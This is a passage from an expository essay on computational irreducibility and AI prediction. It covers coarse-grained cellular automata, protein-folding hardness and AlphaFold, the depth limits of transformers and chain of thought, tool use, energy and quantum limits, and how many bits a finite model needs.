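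P(f_A^N(a)) = f_B(P(a))

for every starting row *a*, where *f*_A^N stands for *N* steps of the original rule. Evolving the row and then projecting it must give the same result as projecting it and then evolving the summaries. Mathematicians say that the two operations commute.

Rule 146 turns a cell black if the three old cells were 001, 100 or 111, and from most starting rows its pattern looks random. Take blocks of three cells, and suppose we summarize a block as black if any of its cells is black. Here are two starting rows, with the middle block three steps later:

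```
start      000 010 000        000 111 000
step 3         101                000
```

Both rows have the summary white, black, white. But the middle block ends up black in the first case and white in the second, so this projection fails the test.

A block now counts as black only if all three of its cells are black. To see that this works, suppose that three neighbouring cells are black. The first of them got its colour from 001, 100 or 111. If it was 001, the second cell's triple began with 01, and both 010 and 011 give white. If it was 100, the second cell's triple began with 00 and must have been 001, but then the third cell's triple began with 01, which also gives white. That leaves 111, which forces the other two triples to be 111. So three black cells in a row can come only from five in a row one step earlier, those five from seven, and those seven from nine. Since 111 gives black,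 nine in a row do produce three in a row three steps later.

Nine cells make three blocks, so a block is solid black after three steps exactly when it and both its neighbours were solid black before. The blocks therefore follow Rule 128, which turns a cell black only if it and both its neighbours were black. Rule 128 has a shortcut, because a block is black after *t* coarse steps exactly when the 2*t* + 1 blocks centred on it all started black.

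Israeli and Goldenfeld count both the smaller number of cells and the much simpler new rule as gains. But the forecast contains little information. If the starting row is random, a given block has a 1 in 2⁶³ chance of being solid black after 30 steps, so the coarse rule almost always predicts "not solid black", without specifying which of the other seven patterns the block has.

The discarded details also affect the original pattern. Changing one mixed block into another can alter the cells over an ever wider region without changing the summaries. Israeli and Goldenfeld call such details relevant, and call details irrelevant if their effects die out after a few steps. A coarse rule that drops only irrelevant details is as complicated as the original. When they dropped only irrelevant details from Rule 146, using blocks of six cells, they could reduce the 64 block patterns only to 62.

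### What the 240 successes amount to

Israeli and Goldenfeld tried every black-and-white projection for blocks of up to four cells, including 65,534 projections per rule at the largest size. They also searched for projections with more colours by merging two block patterns and then merging whatever else the test required. They found a coarse version for 240 of the 256 rules. The 16 exceptions were Rules 30, 45, 106 and 154, together with their mirror images and colour-swapped forms. They suspected that these rules also have coarse versions and that their computers were too slow to find them, but they did not know.

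Rule 110, which is universal, was among the rules that Israeli and Goldenfeld managed to coarse-grain. No row can produce the block 01010 under Rule 110, so that block can appear only at the start. If we label it black and every other block of five cells white, all the labels are white from the first coarse step onwards. The coarse rule is Rule 0, which turns everything white. A universal system can therefore have a predictable coarse version, but this one lets us predict only that 01010 won't reappear, and Israeli and Goldenfeld call it trivial.

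The same trick accounts for most of the 240. In 226 of the 256 rules, some block can't be produced by any row, so each has a coarse version as empty as Rule 110's. The other 14 are sums modulo 2, like Rules 90 and 150, in some cases with a final colour swap, and these already had shortcuts. In each of the remaining 16 rules, the rule simply adds one of the outer cells, as Rule 30 does with the left-hand cell. Every block then has a possible predecessor, so the trick cannot work. We can therefore learn very little from the total about how often a hard system has a useful coarse version.

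It is also a poor guide to which rules are hard. Rule 180 is one of the 16, since it is Rule 154 with left and right exchanged and the colours swapped, yet it has a formula for suitable starting rows. Some coarse statistical questions about Rule 30 are also easy to answer. From a random starting row, every ten-cell pattern is equally likely on every later row, so we can predict how often a pattern will occur without a simulation.

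Some coarse versions are more informative. Rule 184 is a simple model of a one-lane road, in which each black cell is a car that moves right if the next cell is empty. Israeli and Goldenfeld replaced each pair of cells with the number of cars in it, and got a three-colour automaton that tracks empty road, flowing traffic and jams. Their best example of coarsening a universal automaton uses a 14-colour one by Jürgen Albert and Karel Culik, who left some entries of its table unspecified. Israeli and Goldenfeld filled these entries with "keep the old colour" and found a four-colour coarse version in which nothing ever changes. This version shows where three kinds of permanent structure are and omits the more complicated activity around them.

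A universal rule could in principle have a less trivial coarse version. Israeli and Goldenfeld construct one by giving each cell two values, one following Rule 110 and the other Rule 128. Ignoring the first value leaves Rule 128. But the two values never affect each other. Real systems are harder to simplify because the details usually do affect the quantities people care about.

### How exact a prediction has to be

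Tabatabaei Ghomi (2022) argues in *Setting the Demons Loose* that irreducibility rules out prediction only when predictions are held to the highest possible standard. He was responding to philosophers such as Mark Bedau, who define an emergent phenomenon as one that can be derived only by simulation, and who rely on irreducibility to guarantee that there is no other way to derive it.

Tabatabaei Ghomi considers several precise definitions of irreducibility. One is based on the halting problem, which is to decide whether a computation will ever stop. No single program can do this for every program and input, but many separate methods could each work for a large class of cases. Another is Zwirn and Delahaye's definition, which compares how running times grow. That comparison is only certain to hold as runs become infinitely long, and on shorter runs a program whose running time grows faster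 can finish first. A third definition is that the prediction is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP. This applies to exact solutions, and a computer may find approximate ones quickly.

He then points out that real predictions are never perfect and that forecasters grade them. One common grade, the Brier score, adds up the squared gaps between the probabilities a forecaster gave and what happened, then averages over the forecasts. For a forecast of rain or no rain, it ranges from 0 (perfect) to 2. If two forecasters each pick the right outcome on six days out of ten, the one who was 60 per cent confident every day scores 0.48, and the one who was 90 per cent confident every day scores 0.66.

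Bedau later specified that an accurate and complete derivation requires simulation. Tabatabaei Ghomi replies that nobody has predicted any physical system with perfect accuracy and completeness, so under that definition everything in nature would be emergent.

His argument shows that "irreducible" does not imply "unpredictable". It does not show that a good approximate prediction exists in any particular case. His example, the coarse-graining of Rule 110 to Rule 0, does not support his broader claim that irreducibility, however one defines it, disappears in a coarse-grained view.

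A strong objection is that some questions have no useful coarse version. The centre cell of Rule 30 on row one million is a single bit, and noisy measurements can't explain a wrong answer. A forecaster who always gives black a 50 per cent chance gets a Brier score of 0.5 without knowing anything about Rule 30. Cryptography has many such questions. With a modern cipher, decrypting a message with a 128-bit key that has one wrong bit produces only noise.

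Questions about thresholds are an intermediate case. Suppose a model predicts the water level behind a dam to within 10 centimetres. A forecast one metre below the top rules out an overflow, but a forecast five centimetres below doesn't. How much the imprecision matters depends on how often real cases fall near the threshold. Wolfram similarly argues that some aspects of the weather may be quite predictable while "will it rain tomorrow?" has no shortcut.

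### Protein folding in the worst case

A protein is a chain of amino acids that biologists usually assume folds into the shape with the lowest energy, or close to it. The simplest model of this is the HP model, which the biophysicist Ken Dill proposed in the 1980s. Each amino acid is either H, which avoids water, or P, which does not. The chain lies on a square grid without crossing itself. A fold's score is the number of pairs of H's that are neighbours on the grid but not along the chain, and the best fold has the highest score. The smallest interesting example, in Blopig's *What is the hydrophobic-polar (HP) model?*, is the chain HPPH. It scores 0 when straight and 1 when bent into a square, because bending makes its two ends neighbours.

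Longer chains are much harder. Crescenzi, Goldman and colleagues proved in *On the Complexity of Protein Folding* (1998) that finding the best fold in this model is NP-complete. They started from a problem already known to be NP-complete, which is to decide whether a network of linked points has a route between two given points that visits every other point exactly once. They encoded each point as a group of strings of H's and P's, chosen so that the codes of linked points differ in fewer places than the codes of unlinked points (35 places instead of 40 in a network of ten points). To reach the target score, the strings have to pack side by side into a large block of H's, and every mismatch between neighbouring strings lowers the score. The packing reaches the target only if neighbouring groups belong to linked points, and in that case reading the groups from left to right gives the route.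 They then joined all the strings into one chain. So a fast method for folding every HP chain would also find these routes.

The chains in this proof are very different from proteins. For a network of ten points, the construction uses about 18 quadrillion strings, each more than 18 quadrillion units long, while a typical protein has a few hundred amino acids. Short chains could still be hard, and a proof with fewer or shorter strings may exist, but this theorem covers only the hardest chains of each length, as length grows without limit. *Computational Complexity of a Problem in Molecular-Structure Prediction*, which contains an earlier hardness proof for a different model, states that its result applies to algorithms for a mathematical model and does not address how molecules behave.

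Particular chains can be easy even when the general problem is hard. *Long Proteins with Unique Optimal Foldings in the H-P Model* (Aichholzer, Bremner and colleagues) constructs closed chains of every even length and proves that each has exactly one best fold. Approximation also helps with the score. *Fast Protein Folding in the Hydrophobic-hydrophilic Model Within Three-eights of Optimal* (Hart and Istrail, 1995) gives fast algorithms that guarantee roughly a quarter of the best score on the square grid and roughly three-eighths on a cubic grid, where the chain folds in three dimensions. However, a fold with three-eighths of the contacts may look nothing like the best one, so approximating the score would help very little if a biologist wanted the shape.

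### What AlphaFold predicts

AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind entered in a prediction contest in 2020, predicts a protein's folded structure from its sequence and related sequences from other species, without simulating folding or searching for the lowest energy. If two positions tend to mutate together across these relatives, the amino acids there are probably touching in the folded protein. The network combines such clues with patterns it learned from known structures, then gives a position for each atom and a confidence score for each amino acid. A physicist with only the sequence and the laws of motion would not have this evidence. AlphaFold 2 also answers a smaller question than a folding simulation does, because it predicts only the chain's final shape and not how the chain reaches it.

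John Jumper and colleagues reported in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (2021) that AlphaFold 2 had a median backbone error of 0.96 ångström in the contest, which used structures that were not yet public. The error was measured over the best-fitting 95 per cent of each chain, and the next best method's was 2.8 ångströms. In the 2024 round, the assessors reported that for every domain (a section of a protein that folds as a unit), at least one entrant had predicted the right overall fold. Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues (2024) found a median difference of 1.0 ångström between AlphaFold's predictions and crystal structures. Two crystal structures of the same protein, from different kinds of crystal, typically differ by 0.6 ångström.

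AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, also predicts how proteins bind to DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. On a test set of 428 protein structures with a small molecule attached, it placed the molecule within 2 ångströms of its true position about 76 per cent of the time.

AlphaFold tends to fail on certain kinds of proteins. Jumper and colleagues found that accuracy drops substantially when a protein has fewer than about 30 known relatives. AlphaFold 3's developers report that it sometimes predicts a compact shape for stretches of protein that have no fixed shape. They also report that it predicts the closed form of a group of proteins whether or not a drug is attached, although these proteins are open when empty. Gwen Buel and Kylie Walters (2022) found that AlphaFold 2 still predicted the normal fold for proteins with mutations known to disrupt their structure. Devlina Chakravarty and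 colleagues (2024) studied proteins that switch between two different folds. AlphaFold found the second fold for only one of the seven that were not in its training data, even after about 280,000 attempts.

### Coarse criteria or easy proteins

Wolfram attributes AlphaFold's success partly to how people judge it. He likens checking a protein's general shape to telling a cat from a dog in a picture, a task that may suit a network built somewhat like a brain. When he compares predictions with experiments, they agree well for proteins that look simple and often much less well for those that look complicated.

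The accuracy figures count against part of this. A median error of one ångström is not far from the disagreement between two experiments, so the standard isn't purely subjective. His explanation fits better if "coarse" refers to what the prediction leaves out. AlphaFold usually gives one still shape for a molecule that moves, without the path to that shape or the energy that separates it from the alternatives. Several of its failures involve these omissions. For example, whether a mutation unfolds a protein can depend on a small difference in energy.

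A different explanation is that evolved proteins are an easy subset of all possible chains. A cell needs its proteins to fold quickly and reliably into a shape that works, so natural selection removes chains that get stuck or have many equally good folds. Most random chains never settle into a single shape. If this explanation is right, the hardness theorems do not conflict with AlphaFold's success, because they rely on chains that selection would have eliminated. Wolfram himself suggests that the proteins found in biology may share special features and that random sequences might be an unfair test, though he adds that the immune system does produce short random proteins.

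Designed proteins help to separate evolution from ease of folding. AlphaFold 2 does well on many proteins that people have designed by computer and that have no evolutionary relatives. Designers look for chains with one strongly preferred shape, so it may be this preference that makes a protein easy, whether it comes from evolution or from a designer. (The comparison isn't entirely fair, because designers often use AlphaFold to choose which designs to make.)

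The fold-switching proteins suggest that AlphaFold's success comes partly from memorization. They evolved too, so selection alone did not make them easy for AlphaFold to predict. Chakravarty and colleagues concluded that some of its successes on such proteins came from memorizing structures in the training data, not from learning what makes a fold stable. If that is right, accuracy on familiar protein families will overstate accuracy on new ones. That would not show that the new ones are irreducible, because more data or a better method might be enough to predict them.

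AlphaFold is a clear counterexample to one version of the claim that irreducibility limits AI, which infers that a problem is out of reach in practice because it is hard in general. Irreducible details do not limit what an AI system can usefully predict when a coarse answer is enough and someone can find a summary whose future values can be predicted from its current ones. If the question is about one exact bit, or a value very close to a threshold, the system has to do the computation, and the number of steps it can take matters.

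## Counting the steps the AI system can take

Simulating Rule 30 up to row *n* takes about *n*² cell updates. Each cell depends only on the row above, so all the cells in a row can be updated at once, and with enough processors the job takes *n* rounds. Computer scientists call the total number of updates the *work*. The *depth* is the length of the longest chain of updates in which each needs the result of the one before. Extra processors finish the work faster but do not reduce the depth. A transformer, the kind of neural network behind nearly all of today's language models, can do an enormous amount of work on a question, but its depth in a single pass is small and fixed.

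### One pass through the layers

A transformer splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes the lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention gives every token a weighted average of information from other tokens, and a small network then processes each token's list separately. A layer handles all the tokens at once, but it cannot start until the layer below has finished. A model with 96 layers therefore takes 96 steps whether it processes ten tokens or ten thousand.

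Processing tokens in parallel makes training fast, which accounts for much of the transformer's success. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) compares training and generation for a 96-layer model and a text of 32,768 tokens. In training the text already exists, so the model processes all of it in 96 steps. Generating the same text one token at a time takes 3,145,728 steps.

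Suppose a transformer receives a starting row for Rule 110, one cell per token, and has to give the colour of a cell on row *N*. The obvious method uses one layer per row. Attention fetches the colours of the two neighbours, and the small network looks up the new colour in the rule's eight-entry table. A model with 96 layers can reach row 96 this way. A layer can cover *k* rows at once with a bigger table, but the new colour then depends on 2*k* + 1 old cells, so the table needs 2^(2*k*+1) entries. Reaching row 1,000 requires each of the 96 layers to cover 11 rows, which takes about 8 million entries. Reaching row one million requires each to cover 10,417 rows, which takes 2^20,835 entries.

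There might be a cleverer arrangement. To rule out all arrangements at once, we need to describe everything that a fixed number of parallel steps can compute.

### What constant depth can do

A logic circuit is a network of gates, each of which takes in bits and outputs one bit. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate outputs 1 if any of them is, and a NOT gate reverses its single input. A majority gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. With some constant inputs added, it can also test whether at least *k* of its inputs are 1, for any *k*. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. Each circuit accepts inputs of only one length, so solving a problem takes a family of circuits, one for every length *n*. TC0 is the class of problems that can be solved by a family of these circuits whose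 size is at most a fixed power of *n* and whose depth does not grow with *n*.

Constant-depth circuits can compute a great deal. For example, a circuit can test whether an odd number of 1,000 bits are 1 by using 1,000 threshold gates, where gate *k* tests whether at least *k* of the bits are 1. The number is odd exactly when, for some odd *k*, gate *k* outputs 1 and gate *k* + 1 outputs 0. Checking this takes another 500 NOT gates, 500 AND gates and one OR gate, and the depth would be the same for a million bits. Each cell on row *n* of Rule 90 is the sum modulo 2 of certain cells in the starting row, and a test on binary digits identifies those cells, so Rule 90 is in TC0. The number of layers in a transformer therefore doesn't prevent it from predicting Rule 90 any number of steps ahead.

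Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that everything a transformer can compute in one pass lies in TC0. They assumed that every number inside the network has at most about log *n* bits, where *n* is the number of input tokens. Constant-depth circuits can multiply and divide such numbers, and can add up the long lists of them that attention requires. A constant-depth circuit can therefore simulate a transformer with a fixed number of layers. The circuits are also uniform, meaning that one program with very little memory can write out the circuit for any input length, so nobody can hide precomputed answers in them.

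The bound does not depend much on the exact number of bits. David Chiang's *Transformers in Uniform TC0* (2024) extends it to far higher precision than any practical system uses. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) fixes the number of bits and rounds after every addition, as real chips do. Such transformers fall into a smaller class, AC0, which has no majority gates and cannot determine whether a long input contains an odd or even number of 1s. One case remains open, in which floating-point numbers have precision that grows with the input and are rounded after every addition.

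Predicting Rule 110 is P-complete. If one pass of a transformer could do it for every starting row and every *N*, constant-depth circuits could therefore solve every problem in P, which hardly anyone believes is possible.

| Statement | Status |
|---|---|
| The depth of one pass does not grow with *N* | True by design |
| One pass computes only problems in TC0 | Proved, for numbers of limited precision |
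| Predicting Rule 110 from every starting row is P-complete | Proved |
| TC0 differs from P | Unproved, though almost universally believed |
| One pass cannot predict Rule 110 on row *N* for every *N* | Follows if TC0 differs from P |
| Nor can a network whose depth grows like a power of log *N* | Needs the stronger belief that TC, which allows such depths, differs from P |

Even if TC0 differs from P, the theorem doesn't imply that a 96-layer model must fail at any particular row, such as row 200. Merrill and Sabharwal point out that their result applies to large enough inputs, and that a transformer may easily solve the same problems when *n* is small. The result also applies only to computing exact answers for every starting row.

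### The Serial Scaling Hypothesis

Liu and colleagues extend this theory to machine learning as a whole. They hypothesize that progress on many important problems requires longer chains of dependent steps, not just more parallel computation. Researchers usually report a model's computation as a single total, which does not distinguish a wide network from a deep one.

The class TC*ⁱ* is like TC0, except that the depth may grow in proportion to (log *n*)*ⁱ*, and TC is all of these classes together. For an input of a million bits, log₂ *n* is about 20, so (log₂ *n*)² is about 400 and (log₂ *n*)³ about 8,000. Liu and colleagues call a problem parallel if it is in TC and inherently serial if it is not. They assume that TC is smaller than P, since otherwise no problem in P would count as serial. They propose that four families of problems are inherently serial.

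Liu and colleagues write that finding a cell on row *N* of Rule 110, a cellular automaton, requires simulating every step in sequence. This is a stronger claim than P-completeness establishes, and the table trick is a counterexample. For row one million, a table of about 2 million entries covers ten rows at a time, so 100,000 dependent look-ups replace a million dependent steps. The method counts as efficient because the table's size is only about 2*N*. P-completeness does make it implausible that the chain of dependent steps could be as short as a power of log *N*.

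The next family is many-body mechanics, where the task is to predict the positions of *N* particles at a later time to limited precision. Someone could in principle arrange the particles to carry out any computation, much as Wolfram argued for gases of hard spheres. Liu and colleagues apply this to video generators. If a ball rolls behind a wall and the model has not kept track of it, the model has to work through all the collisions since the ball was last visible, and one pass may have too few sequential steps to do that. They suggest this may help explain why generated videos often break the laws of physics.

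One theorem about sequential decisions, such as those in games and robot control, uses a game in which the player sees two logic circuits, chooses one, and earns more the deeper a signal of 1 travels into it. One of the circuits is a plain chain of known length, so a good player's choice reveals roughly how deep the signal goes in the other. Even estimating that depth to within a constant factor is P-complete. If TC differs from P, no parallel method can play all such games even approximately well. The theorem does not show that walking or chess is this hard to parallelize. The evidence on walking is experimental. In a simulated humanoid task, a network with 8 layers of 256 units did better than one with 4 layers of 4,096 units.

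The last family is mathematical question answering. A school word problem can be represented as a graph of quantities, each calculated from others, so solving it resembles the P-complete problem of working out a circuit's output. Liu and colleagues say only that this family is "likely" serial. They cite tests on four sets of mathematics problems in which longer chains of reasoning did better than a majority vote among shorter ones using the same total number of tokens. The results fit the hypothesis, but they would also fit the simpler explanation that several short attempts tend to repeat the same mistake.

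Their table of methods, slightly reworded, is this:

| Method | Can its steps run in parallel? | Can it solve inherently serial problems? |
|---|---|---|
| Plain feedforward networks, one pass | Yes | No |
| Transformers, one pass | Yes | No |
| State-space models such as Mamba, one pass | Yes | No |
| Recurrent networks | No | Yes |
| Networks that repeat their layers | No | Yes |
| Chain of thought | No | Yes |
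| Diffusion models built on a TC0 network | Not at present | No |

State-space models differ from recurrent networks in the same way that Rule 90 differs from Rule 30. Both carry an internal state from one token to the next. In a state-space model, each step changes the state linearly, by multiplying it by a fixed matrix *M*, so we can compute the effect of *k* steps directly as *M*ᵏ without working through the steps between. A recurrent network applies a nonlinear function to its state at each step, and nobody knows a general way to skip ahead.

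The surprising entry is for diffusion models, which start with random noise and remove a little of it in each of *T* steps until an image or a text remains. The error from using too few steps shrinks roughly in proportion to *d*/*T*, where *d* is the number of independent ways in which a correct output can vary. If *d* stays fixed as the problem grows, some fixed *T* already gives the right answer more than half the time, and a fixed number of TC0 passes is still in TC0. A majority vote over enough runs then removes the randomness. Liu and colleagues conclude that any problem such a model solves reliably is in TC0, even if the model takes infinitely many steps. They show only that the right circuits exist, and finding them might take exponential time. In experiments consistent with this result, image quality stopped improving at around 300 steps, and one language model did about as well with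 32 steps as with 1,024.

The theorem does not apply when *d* grows with the problem. This is a large exception, and it may cover a diffusion model that writes out a long solution with all its intermediate results. The theorem also does not apply to a network that was trained badly or for some purpose other than removing noise.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge other limits to their case. Their distinction would no longer hold if TC turned out to equal P. Even when a problem is serial in general, a parallel method can sometimes solve most of the cases that occur in practice, or give a good enough approximate answer. For problems harder than P, the exponential amount of work matters more than the length of the chain of steps. Their results also concern trained networks, and they report that they tried and failed to prove something similar about training itself.

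### Writing down intermediate steps

The bound on depth applies to one pass, but a language model makes one pass for each token it generates. In a chain of thought, the model generates intermediate text and takes that text as input before it answers, so each new token can depend on all the earlier ones.

Li and colleagues proved that *T* tokens of this kind are enough to evaluate any circuit with *T* gates. Their construction uses one token per gate. Suppose the circuit computes "*b* and not *a*", with *a* = 0 and *b* = 1. The model first fetches *a* by attention, negates it and writes 1. It then fetches *b* and that 1, and writes the answer, which is also 1. Each gate needs only a shallow computation, and once its value is written, the first layer of the next pass can use it. A model with a fixed number of layers can therefore evaluate a chain of gates as long as the number of tokens allows.

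The tokens have to record intermediate results. In an earlier experiment that Li and colleagues cite, a model that wrote a row of dots as long as the chain did no better than one that answered immediately. The chain also has to be long. A chain of only 20 binary tokens has about a million possible versions, and a parallel circuit can try them all at once and keep the consistent one. In this theoretical model, a chain of about log *n* tokens doesn't expand the class of problems that can be solved in one pass.

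*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows that a transformer whose chain of thought grows in proportion to the input length *n* can simulate any machine that has a fixed number of internal states and reads its input once. With a number of tokens polynomial in *n*, it can solve exactly the problems in P. The proof requires small changes to the standard transformer design, and Merrill and Sabharwal warn that running a large transformer polynomially many times is probably intractable in practice.

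For Rule 110, one token per cell is enough, because attention can fetch the three cells above it. A cell on row *N* depends on about *N*² earlier cells, so computing a cell on row 1,000 takes about a million tokens, and computing one on row one million takes about a trillion.

Li and colleagues also trained small transformers to test whether this difference appears in practice. One task was to combine a long sequence of rearrangements of five objects, which a transformer cannot do in one pass at every length unless TC0 is larger than most people believe. Without a chain of thought, accuracy stayed mostly around 20 per cent, no better than guessing among five positions. With a chain of thought, the networks learned the task well. The comparison was fairer because the networks without a chain received the same partial results as extra labels during training, although they could not write them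 down and read them back.

### Universality without training

These proofs show that suitable weights exist, but not what an actual model can do. In *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026) tested Llama-4-17B-128E-Instruct, a model that anyone can download. They translated a small universal Turing machine into 1,857 rules, each of which replaces two symbols with one or two others, and found a prompt that makes the model apply every rule correctly. An outer loop shows the model two symbols at a time and adds its output to the end of a growing string. Because the model's output was deterministic and they checked all 1,857 cases, this amounts to a proof that the model and the loop together can carry out any computation, given unlimited memory.

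They got the same result from untrained networks with random weights by training a separate encoder and decoder to translate the symbols into inputs for which the random network gives the right outputs. They conclude that training makes language models' computational power easier to use, since people can then give instructions in ordinary language, but is not the source of that power.

Simple rules can be enough for universality, so this result is less remarkable than it sounds. Rule 110 is universal with only eight table entries. In this experiment the model serves as a look-up table with 1,857 entries, and the loop and the growing string supply everything else. An ordinary program with the same table would be just as universal and vastly faster, since a model of this size performs tens of billions of arithmetic operations per token. The result does refute the argument that language models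 fail at some reasoning task because that kind of computation is beyond them in principle. It doesn't make the computation any faster, and Lewandowski and colleagues write that computational complexity limits what anyone can get out of a model in practice.

### Running the process instead

A model can find the value of a Rule 30 cell by writing and running a ten-line program, so it doesn't have to work the value out token by token. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agentic language model as a model plus a harness, the surrounding code that calls the model, passes its requests to outside tools and returns the results. If those tools include a simulator, the number of layers in the model no longer matters for this kind of question.

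For row one million, a chain of thought with one token per cell takes about a trillion tokens, which would take more than 300 years at 100 tokens a second. Wolfram's desktop computer would need about 40 seconds at the speed he reported.

Simulation also takes energy, and physics sets a minimum for part of it. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing one bit of information must release at least *kT* ln 2 of heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the absolute temperature. At 300 K, about room temperature, this is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A billion steps of Rule 30 take about 10¹⁸ cell updates. If each update erases one bit, the minimum is about 3 millijoules, roughly the energy needed to lift a sheet of paper by six centimetres.

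The desktop would need a little over a year for a billion steps. If it draws 100 watts, it would use about 4 billion joules, or 1,100 kilowatt-hours, which is more than a trillion times Landauer's minimum. A computer could in principle use even less than the minimum by keeping all its intermediate results, so that it erases nothing, but this would take a great deal of memory. Thermodynamics therefore does not rule out a billion steps of Rule 30, and it leaves a lot of room for more efficient machines.

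The time could also fall a lot, because the 10¹⁸ updates need only a billion sequential steps. A chip that updated a whole row at each tick of a one-gigahertz clock would finish in a second, although it would need about two billion cells. Such improvements eventually stop being enough, since ten times as many rows always require a hundred times as many updates. At 10²¹ steps, even Landauer's minimum energy for the updates is several times what humanity uses in a year.

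### Quantum systems

For some quantum systems, running the process on an ordinary computer is not a realistic fallback. A qubit is the quantum counterpart of a bit. The general state of *n* qubits has a number, called an amplitude, for each of the 2ⁿ patterns of 0s and 1s, so every extra qubit doubles the description. At 16 bytes per amplitude, storing the state of 50 qubits takes about 18 million gigabytes. A general state of 300 qubits has more amplitudes than there are atoms in the observable universe.

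The doubling alone doesn't make a system hard to simulate. A table of probabilities for *n* coins also has 2ⁿ entries, yet you can simulate the coins by tossing them. Amplitudes are harder to simulate because they can be negative or complex, so different routes to the same outcome can cancel out, and a simulation that follows one route at a time leaves out this cancellation. Even so, many quantum systems have compact descriptions that physicists use every day.

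Quantum Frontiers' *Can AI Predict the Quantum Universe?* (2025) discusses what this means for the claim, which Hassabis also makes, that a classical learning algorithm can model any pattern in nature. The best-known quantum experiments are weak counterexamples. In 2024 a Google chip took minutes to draw samples from a quantum state, a task that would take the best classical computers an estimated 10²⁵ years. But the samples look featureless, and a second run gives a seemingly unrelated list, so an AI system that fails to predict them has not missed any pattern that an experiment could check.

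Chemistry and materials science have many open problems that exceed current classical methods, such as the electronic structure of FeMoco, the cluster of atoms bacteria use to turn nitrogen from the air into ammonia. Quantum Frontiers argues that there may be no fundamental barrier to solving this problem classically, because complexity theory describes how the required computation grows with problem size, and a single molecule has a fixed size. That is correct, but the fixed amount of computation could still be too large to carry out. The better argument is that a classical network can learn from solved cases and fill in the rest, because the properties of a system with a fixed number of adjustable parameters usually vary smoothly with those parameters. A quantum computer might be the only practical source of enough solved cases, but it would not be needed for predictions after the network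 was trained.

A real limit on classical AI would need a signal that meets three conditions:

- A quantum computer can calculate it efficiently, which means among other things that it does not become exponentially faint as the system grows.
- An ideal quantum computer can check it, as it can check the average value of a measurement.
- It is hard to calculate classically for typical settings of the system, with a number of settings that grows with the system's size.

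The last condition is stricter than most hardness results about cellular automata and proteins, which concern only the worst inputs. If all three conditions hold, there may be no classical model of polynomial size that can predict the signal, even with training data. Google has demonstrated the first example, according to Quantum Frontiers. Its researchers ran a random quantum circuit forwards, disturbed it, ran it backwards, and measured how far the disturbance had spread. The classical hardness of such signals rests on conjectures, as the hardness of Rule 110 does. Random circuits are also laboratory constructions, and it is not known how common such signals are in nature.

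Maria Spiropulu and Hartmut Neven (2026) are more confident. They write in *Daedalus* that AI with access to quantum hardware will have capabilities that AI on classical hardware cannot have. Neven runs Google's quantum computing laboratory, so he has an interest in the answer, but the claim may still be right. If it is, the limit comes from the hardware, because a language model can send a job to a quantum computer as easily as to a simulator.

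If a problem is inherently serial, an AI system that must answer in one pass will fail once the problem is large enough. A system that can write intermediate steps or run a program faces only the limits on time and memory that anyone else would face. If the problem is parallel, the number of layers is not an obstacle in principle, but the network may still be too small to hold the solution.

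## Counting the bits a finite model needs

There are only 2^*B* strings of *B* bits, so a model stored in *B* bits is one of at most 2^*B* possible models, whether the bits hold network weights, polynomial coefficients or a table. If a task could require any one of more than 2^*B* functions, no *B*-bit model can match at least one of them, however well its developers train it and however many steps it takes.

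The simplest case is a Boolean function of *n* inputs, which gives a yes or a no for each of the 2ⁿ possible input patterns. Its full table takes 2ⁿ bits, so there are 2^(2ⁿ) such functions. With three inputs there are eight patterns and 256 functions, which are the 256 rules for the simplest cellular automata. A type of model that can represent any Boolean function of *n* inputs therefore needs at least 2ⁿ bits. With ten fewer bits, it can represent at most one in 1,024 of these functions.

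A model with a trillion parameters of 16 bits each has 1.6 × 10¹³ bits. That would be enough to store any Boolean function of 43 inputs, which takes 8.8 × 10¹² bits. Each additional input doubles the storage needed, so the model could not store every function of 44 inputs.

Allowing mistakes saves surprisingly little storage. Suppose the model may be wrong on up to a tenth of the patterns. Each model then covers the roughly 2^(0.47 × 2ⁿ) functions that differ from it in up to a tenth of the table, where 0.47 is the entropy in bits of a coin that lands heads nine times in ten. Dividing the 2^(2ⁿ) possible functions by this number leaves about 2^(0.53 × 2ⁿ) models, so the task still takes about 0.53 × 2ⁿ bits. The saving is slightly less than half, so the same storage could handle about one more input.

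### Smooth functions

Temperature, pressure and most other physical quantities vary continuously, and there are infinitely many continuous functions, so no finite model can match them all exactly. If *N*(*e*) is the smallest number of models needed to approximate every function in a class to within some error *e*, then log₂ *N*(*e*) is the metric entropy of the class at that error.

*Deep Neural Network Approximation Theory* (Elbrächter, Perekrestenko and colleagues, 2019) describes the code behind this definition. The code numbers *N*(*e*) reference functions, chosen so that every function in the class lies within *e* of one of them. It stores a function as the number of the nearest reference function, which takes log₂ *N*(*e*) bits, rounded up. No method can use fewer bits, because any set of models that comes within *e* of every function in the class is itself a set of reference functions.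 *Do Neural Networks Really Beat the Curse of Dimensionality?* (Mao and Xu, 2026) states the same fact in terms of error. The smallest worst-case error that any method can reach with *m* bits is the smallest radius at which 2^*m* balls cover the class.

Consider the functions on the interval from 0 to 1 whose slope is never steeper than 1. Modeling every one of them to within an error of *e* takes at least *k* bits if 1/*k* is more than 2*e*. The proof divides the interval into *k* equal pieces and puts a tent on each, which starts at zero, climbs with slope 1 to the middle and comes back down. Each tent has height 1/(2*k*) and can point up or down, which gives 2^*k* functions. Any two of them differ by 1/*k* at the tip of some tent, so no single model can be within *e* of both. The class therefore needs at least 2^*k* different models, which take at least *k* bits to tell apart. For an error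 of 0.01, this gives at least 49 bits.

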